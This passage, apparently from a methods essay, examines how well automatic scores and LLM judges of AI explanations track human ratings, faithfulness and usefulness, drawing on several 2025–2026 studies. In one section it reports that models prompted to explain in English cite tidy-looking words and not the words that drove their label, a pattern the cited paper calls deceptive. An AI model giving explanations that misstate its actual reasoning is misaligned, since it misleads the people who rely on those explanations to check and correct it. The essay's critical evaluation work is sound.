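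The researcher can test for an offset by predicting ratings from the score and the condition together, as in Prentice's test. A clear effect of the condition means explanations with equal scores get different ratings in the two conditions. Using the score alone then gives a wrong estimate of the difference in ratings between the conditions, though the direction may still be right.

The decisive evidence for a difference between two conditions comes from human ratings of both. The same people should rate both explanations of each input, in random order, so that strict raters and difficult inputs affect both conditions equally. The researcher then averages the differences in rating across inputs. If these differences have a standard deviation of one point on the 5-point scale, 100 inputs give a 95% interval of about ±0.2 points, and detecting a true difference of 0.25 points with 80% probability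 takes about 125 inputs. Using the automatic score as a control variate can make the estimate more precise if differences in score correlate with differences in rating.

Banerjee and colleagues could partly do this with the ratings they already have. Even if "100 per condition" means only 100 explanations in the input's language and 100 in English, the difference between the two mean ratings would have a 95% interval of about ±0.28 points, assuming independent explanations and a standard deviation of one point. That interval is narrow enough to show a clear preference for either language.

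Testing whether span agreement can replace ratings in future comparisons takes more data. For each of the 24 combinations of task, language and model, the researcher would need the change in mean rating as well as the change in span agreement, and would then correlate the two sets of changes. If the 24 comparisons were independent and ρ were 0.67, the 95% interval would be 0.33 to 0.86. The real uncertainty would be greater because the comparisons share inputs and involve only two models. Narrowing the interval would require human ratings for more models, languages or kinds of prompt.

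## Failures that a good correlation does not reveal

A metric that has a correlation of 0.67 with plausibility ratings can still have either of two serious problems. First, its scores may stop correlating with people's ratings when the explanations differ from those in the validation study. Collecting ratings of the new explanations would reveal this. Second, the scores may still correlate with plausibility ratings, but the developer may need to know something else, such as whether an explanation is faithful or helps anyone make a better decision. Collecting more plausibility ratings would not reveal this problem.

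### Length and other shortcuts

A score can correlate well with human ratings by relying on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies quality but isn't part of it. The best-known example is length. Longer explanations often contain more reasons, so people may rate them higher, and a score that increases with length will then correlate with the ratings. If a developer changes the prompt so that the model writes longer explanations with no better reasons, the score will rise without any improvement in the ratings.

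*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on LLM judges, demonstrates a test for length bias. It uses simulated ratings of requests written by language learners, with a bias towards length built into the judges' scores. None of the tutorial's earlier checks, on consistency and on agreement with people, detected the bias. To detect it, the tutorial subtracts the average human rating of each text from the judges' score and regresses the difference on length. Each additional standard deviation of length (9.5 words) raised the judges' scores by 0.23 points more than it raised people's.

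The test uses the difference because people also rated longer texts higher. Their preference is partly justified, since being polite takes more words, so only the judges' additional preference for length counts as bias. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.87 between the judges and the people, so a bias of this size can exist even when agreement is far better than 0.67. Because the data are simulated, they don't show how large the bias is in real judges.

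Adding more judges does not correct a bias they share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also agreed with the model's own questionnaire answers, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Length and formatting did not explain this agreement. Two automatic measures can therefore agree, and so appear valid, when neither matches human ratings.

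Other shortcuts concern the reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models preferred eloquent but less accurate answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a tendency to judge only the final result and overlook faulty reasoning. Its example is the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits, which reaches a correct conclusion through faulty logic. The paper also notes that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and LLM judges. Weaknesses that LLM judges share with people are especially hard to find in a validation study because they raise the correlation with human ratings.

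### Judges misled by explanations

An explanation can also mislead a judge about whether the answer is right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 language models an image, a question and a proposed answer. The models chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Of the 180 answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong. The researchers kept each answer fixed and varied only the supporting explanation, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote. The table gives averages over the 14 judges:

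| | No explanation | Plain justification | Reasoning generated with the answer | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Without explanations, the judges rejected about 41 of the 96 wrong answers and accepted 64 of the 84 right ones. With plain justifications, they rejected only 29 wrong answers and accepted 73 right ones. These changes nearly cancel, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points from 58.3%, which doesn't show how much worse the judges became at rejecting wrong answers.

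Signal detection theory distinguishes a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) from its reluctance to accept any answer at all (the criterion, c). With z for the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve,

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)].

The average rates in the table give a d′ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain justifications, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both values for each judge and also found a clear shift towards acceptance, with no clear change in the ability to discriminate.

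A rank correlation does not change when every item's score shifts by the same amount, but such a shift matters to anyone using the judge to estimate how often a model is right. These judges would have put that figure at 67% when they saw only the answers and at 78% when they also saw plain justifications. The true figure was 47%. A developer comparing two equally accurate models, only one of which explains its answers, would wrongly conclude that the one with explanations is more accurate.

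The shift depended on what the explanation said. Generic text that supported no particular answer made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 judges much less willing. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain justifications. Lack of knowledge did not fully explain the problem. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, but persuasive arguments still reduced their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

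The averages overstate the risk for the stronger judges. Plain justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 21 points among the eight open models but by only 1.5 points among the six proprietary ones. The rate fell by 4 to 8 points for four of the proprietary models and rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, although explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers on a separate set of questions. Telling the judges to decide conservatively helped on average, but it raised one model's rejection rate by 23 points and lowered another's by one. Developers therefore need to test the judge they plan to use by showing it the same right and wrong answers with and without explanations.

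### Arguments that change people's ratings

People are open to the same influence, and it affects the ratings that researchers use to validate scores. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate how plausible answers to commonsense questions were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer alongside an argument for it written by GPT-4o, five alongside a GPT-4o argument against it, and five alongside both. The ratings without arguments came from the team's earlier study.

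| Question set and answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, right answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General knowledge, right answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General knowledge, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against right answers lowered people's ratings of them by more than a point. Supporting arguments raised ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered ratings of right ones, so the gap between the two shrank by more than 40%. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes people wonder whether it is obvious. Among the 17 language models that rated the same material, supporting arguments on average raised ratings of both right and wrong answers, so the same argument can raise an LLM judge's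 rating of a right answer and lower a person's.

The baseline ratings came from different people at a different time, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when collected again, which could explain part of the shift. It can't explain all of it, because arguments against wrong answers lowered ratings that were already low. For the social questions, the shift with supporting arguments was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

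People in this experiment rated answers, not explanations, but the two are hard to separate in a plausibility study. Banerjee and colleagues' raters did not see the correct label, so an explanation that made a wrong label look reasonable may well have got a high rating for that reason. Span agreement gives such an explanation a low score if the model cited the wrong words, so some of the disagreement between the score and the raters could be due to the raters' mistakes. An LLM judge that made the same mistakes would correlate more strongly with their ratings.

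### Faithfulness and the language of explanations

Even raters whom no argument could sway would be unable to tell whether an explanation is faithful. The masking test that Banerjee and colleagues used for this gives comprehensiveness, the share of inputs on which the label changes when they mask the cited words. Sufficiency is the share on which the label stays the same when they mask everything *except* the cited words. With f for the model's label,

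comprehensiveness = share of inputs with f(input without the cited words) ≠ f(input)

sufficiency = share of inputs with f(cited words alone) = f(input).

If the model relied on the cited words, both should be high, because the label would depend on those words and need little else.

A longer version of the umbrella example illustrates comprehensiveness. The premise, in Hindi, is "It was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house." Asked to explain in Hindi, the model cited "it was raining" and "took an umbrella". Masking both phrases changed the label from "entailment" to "neutral", so the explanation counts as 1 towards comprehensiveness. Asked to explain in English, the model cited only "it was raining". Masking that phrase left the label at "entailment", so the explanation counts as 0. The English explanation still reads well, since it says the rain directly supports the hypothesis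 that she used an umbrella.

The paper classifies this case as "high span agreement, low comprehensiveness" and calls the pattern deceptive. But span agreement also fell, from 0.67 to 0.50, which would have warned a developer watching that score. By the paper's own definitions, the example belongs with the cases in which both measures fall, which make up 22% of the inference problems for this model. The deceptive pattern, in which span agreement rises as comprehensiveness falls, makes up 41%. In the shorter version of the example, the model cited the same two phrases whichever language it explained in, so span agreement could not have changed.

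The overall results support the paper's claim better than the example does. The table gives the average change in comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the switch to English explanations:

| Task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | −0.109 | +0.082 |
| FEVER | −0.236 | +0.149 |
| HateXplain | −0.084 | +0.065 |

In all 24 combinations of task, language and model, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose. Span agreement rose in 16 and fell in eight. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5 7B on Hindi fact-checking, comprehensiveness dropped from 0.579 to 0.101 while span agreement rose from 0.197 to 0.243. Label accuracy hardly changed. The fall in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19 of the 24 combinations, and on the inference problems it persisted across five rewordings of the prompt.

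Banerjee and colleagues conclude that instructing the model to explain in English leads it to cite words that make a neat summary instead of the words that determined its label. The number of words cited can't account for this, because citing more would tend to raise both measures and citing fewer would tend to lower both, but they moved in opposite directions.

A fall in comprehensiveness and a rise in sufficiency both mean that the label changed less often after masking. With English explanations, the label was therefore more stable whichever part of the input the researchers hid. Another possible explanation is that, if the model also labelled the masked inputs under the English instruction, that instruction may have made its labels more stable, whatever words it cited. The published averages fit this account. In 49 of the 54 combinations of task, setting and model, comprehensiveness and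 sufficiency add up to between 0.84 and 1.00. Each therefore nearly determines the other, and the 24 rises in sufficiency add little evidence beyond the 24 falls in comprehensiveness. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen words would help to test this explanation. If the label also became more stable under random masking, the choice of cited words would not be the cause.

On either account, validating span agreement could not have revealed the change. A developer who picked the language with higher span agreement would have chosen English in 16 of the 24 combinations, although English had lower comprehensiveness in all 16.

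### Satisfaction and usefulness

Developers may care less about faithfulness than about whether explanations help people. Sun calls this separate property utility and defines it as whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. In several experiments, ratings were a poor guide to utility.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics through a program that recommended moves. One group received no explanations, another received empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". In test puzzles without the program's help, the group given useful explanations scored higher than the group given empty ones (0.129 against 0.102, on a measure that rewards speed and few moves). But the groups did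 not differ clearly in satisfaction or in how much explanatory power they saw in the program's explanations.

The data don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality, because people who received no explanations were about as satisfied as everyone else. The data also don't show that empty and useful explanations are equally satisfying, because with groups of about 30 people, the study would usually detect only differences of 0.7 standard deviations or more. The difference in test scores is uncertain too, because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, and the other 208 came from only 70 people.

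Two other studies also found differences in performance that people's ratings did not reflect. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), useful explanations improved performance more than empty ones, but neither the type of explanation nor people's performance affected their satisfaction with the program. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out an AI agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. Two methods received similar ratings for ease and understanding, although people's accuracy with them differed by 20%.

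Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, where they generated explanations for commonsense questions with two versions of GPT-2. Raters found valid reasoning in 29% of the explanations from one version and 11% from the other. But a classifier that used the explanations to choose answers was right 46% of the time with the better-rated set and 47% with the worse-rated one. The study is mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 wrote poor explanations and text that helps a classifier may not help a person.

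### Understanding

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with what people had learned about a system. The researchers showed 200 people curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. They simulated the AI, so they knew its exact rule. Curves in one class had a peak in a certain stretch, and curves in the other had a valley there. Each curve came with a highlight that showed where to look. The highlight overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, with about 50 people in each group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 more.

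People predicted the AI's decisions correctly 69% of the time with fully correct highlights, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%. Guessing gives 50%. Their sense of understanding fell much less. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% in the two lowest groups, where almost nobody could predict much better than by guessing.

Participants rated the explanations on five questions about qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Their answers correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but at no more than 0.24 with accuracy, averaged over the groups. In the group shown fully correct highlights, the correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, while in the other groups most were near zero. Near-zero correlations are expected in the two lowest groups, because accuracy hardly varied there. The difference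 between the fully correct group and the 85% group is more informative but still tentative, because the confidence intervals overlap. With 51 people, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.64, and a correlation of zero has an interval of −0.28 to 0.28.

A perfect measure of faithfulness would not have solved the problem either. The researchers set the correctness of the highlights themselves, so it had no measurement error, yet 28 of the 51 people shown perfect highlights got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right. Reducing overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small gains in correctness near the top of the scale help people.

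### Questions with a checkable answer

Defenders of automatic evaluation can reply that these failures come from asking vague questions such as "How convincing is this?", which has no correct answer beyond people's opinions. If developers ask a judge questions whose answers they can check, they can measure its accuracy without human ratings, and it may turn out to be very accurate.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. It examines explanations of denied requests, such as applications for public housing. In one case, a family has assets above the legal limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model's explanation is that the family's assets are too high. That is true, but if the family gets its assets under the limit and reapplies, the application will still fail because the family owns a suitable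 home.

Arunkumar says that an explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. When there are several independent reasons for a denial, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from each. A program can check this exactly, because the rules are explicit. (Another language model first extracts the cited facts from the text, and its extractions led to the same verdict as a person's in 95% of a sample of 200.)

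Three language models then judged 2,800 explanations of denials from 20 models, all in cases with more than one reason for denial. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were correct and whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. The table reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen explanation with recourse validity gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one without it. Ties count as half, and guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

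| Judge | Asked whether the reasons are correct | Asked whether acting on them would work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for correctness, understandably, since the reasons were mostly true. When the question changed, the same judge went from nearly useless to nearly perfect on the same explanations. GPT-6 Luna's average ratings for the question about outcomes also ranked the 20 models almost exactly as the exact check did (ρ = 0.99). When the prompt asked only for overall quality, the correlation was still 0.89.

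This is a strong result, so a developer with a checkable question may not need human ratings to choose a judge. But it doesn't extend to every judge or question. Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67 on the same question, and without the exact check nobody would have known which judge to trust. Where rules are explicit enough for an exact check, the developer can use that check instead of a judge. A judge is useful for similar cases without explicit rules, but the developer then has to assume that its accuracy carries over to them.

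Recourse validity also overstates how much an explanation helps, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation never says which. When three smaller models had to say what to change, their advice worked exactly as written in 59 to 64% of the explanations that had recourse validity. No applicants took part in the study, so it can't show whether people would understand the advice or act on it.

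Ratings, automatic scores and usefulness can also agree. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a computed measure of the expected usefulness of directions predicted both how helpful people found them and how well people then navigated. Each step up from bad to medium to good directions shortened their routes by about 3.7 units. Unlike overlap with a reference, the measure modelled the task people had to perform. The researchers could trust it because they had observed people doing that task.

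### Human evaluations that remain necessary

Developers still need human ratings when they apply a score to new material. A correlation may not hold for a new model, prompt or language, and it may also fail once developers optimize for the score, as Goodhart's law predicts. The raters should resemble the people who will read the explanations, because two panels can disagree even when each is reliable. The sample should include explanations of wrong answers and explanations that are unusually long or short for their score. With noise like that in the tutorial's simulation, 100 rated explanations would be enough to estimate a length bias to within about 0.09 points per standard deviation of length. Three ratings of each explanation would cost about $60 at the rates assumed earlier.

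If an explanation is meant to help people do something, developers also have to measure how well people do it. Suitable tasks include predicting the model's next decision, spotting its mistakes or solving a similar problem alone. The chess study suggests two comparison groups, one without explanations and one with empty ones, since a gain over no explanation could come from having any text at all. The task should include cases in which the model is wrong, because persuasive explanations do the most harm there. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy with 80% probability. At £3 each, their 200 participants cost about £600 before fees. Plausibility ratings are cheaper, but they don't measure how well people perform the task.

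Open comments can reveal problems that don't show up in ratings or task scores. Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people in the 100% group who predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions correctly, only 12 named the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Across all groups, 23 people wrote only about the highlights and not the curve underneath, which suggests that the format confused them. Comments can't replace the prediction task, because some people may have understood the pattern without being able to put it into words. But they are practical to collect, and two researchers were able to sort all 200 answers by hand, agreeing on 173 before discussing the rest.
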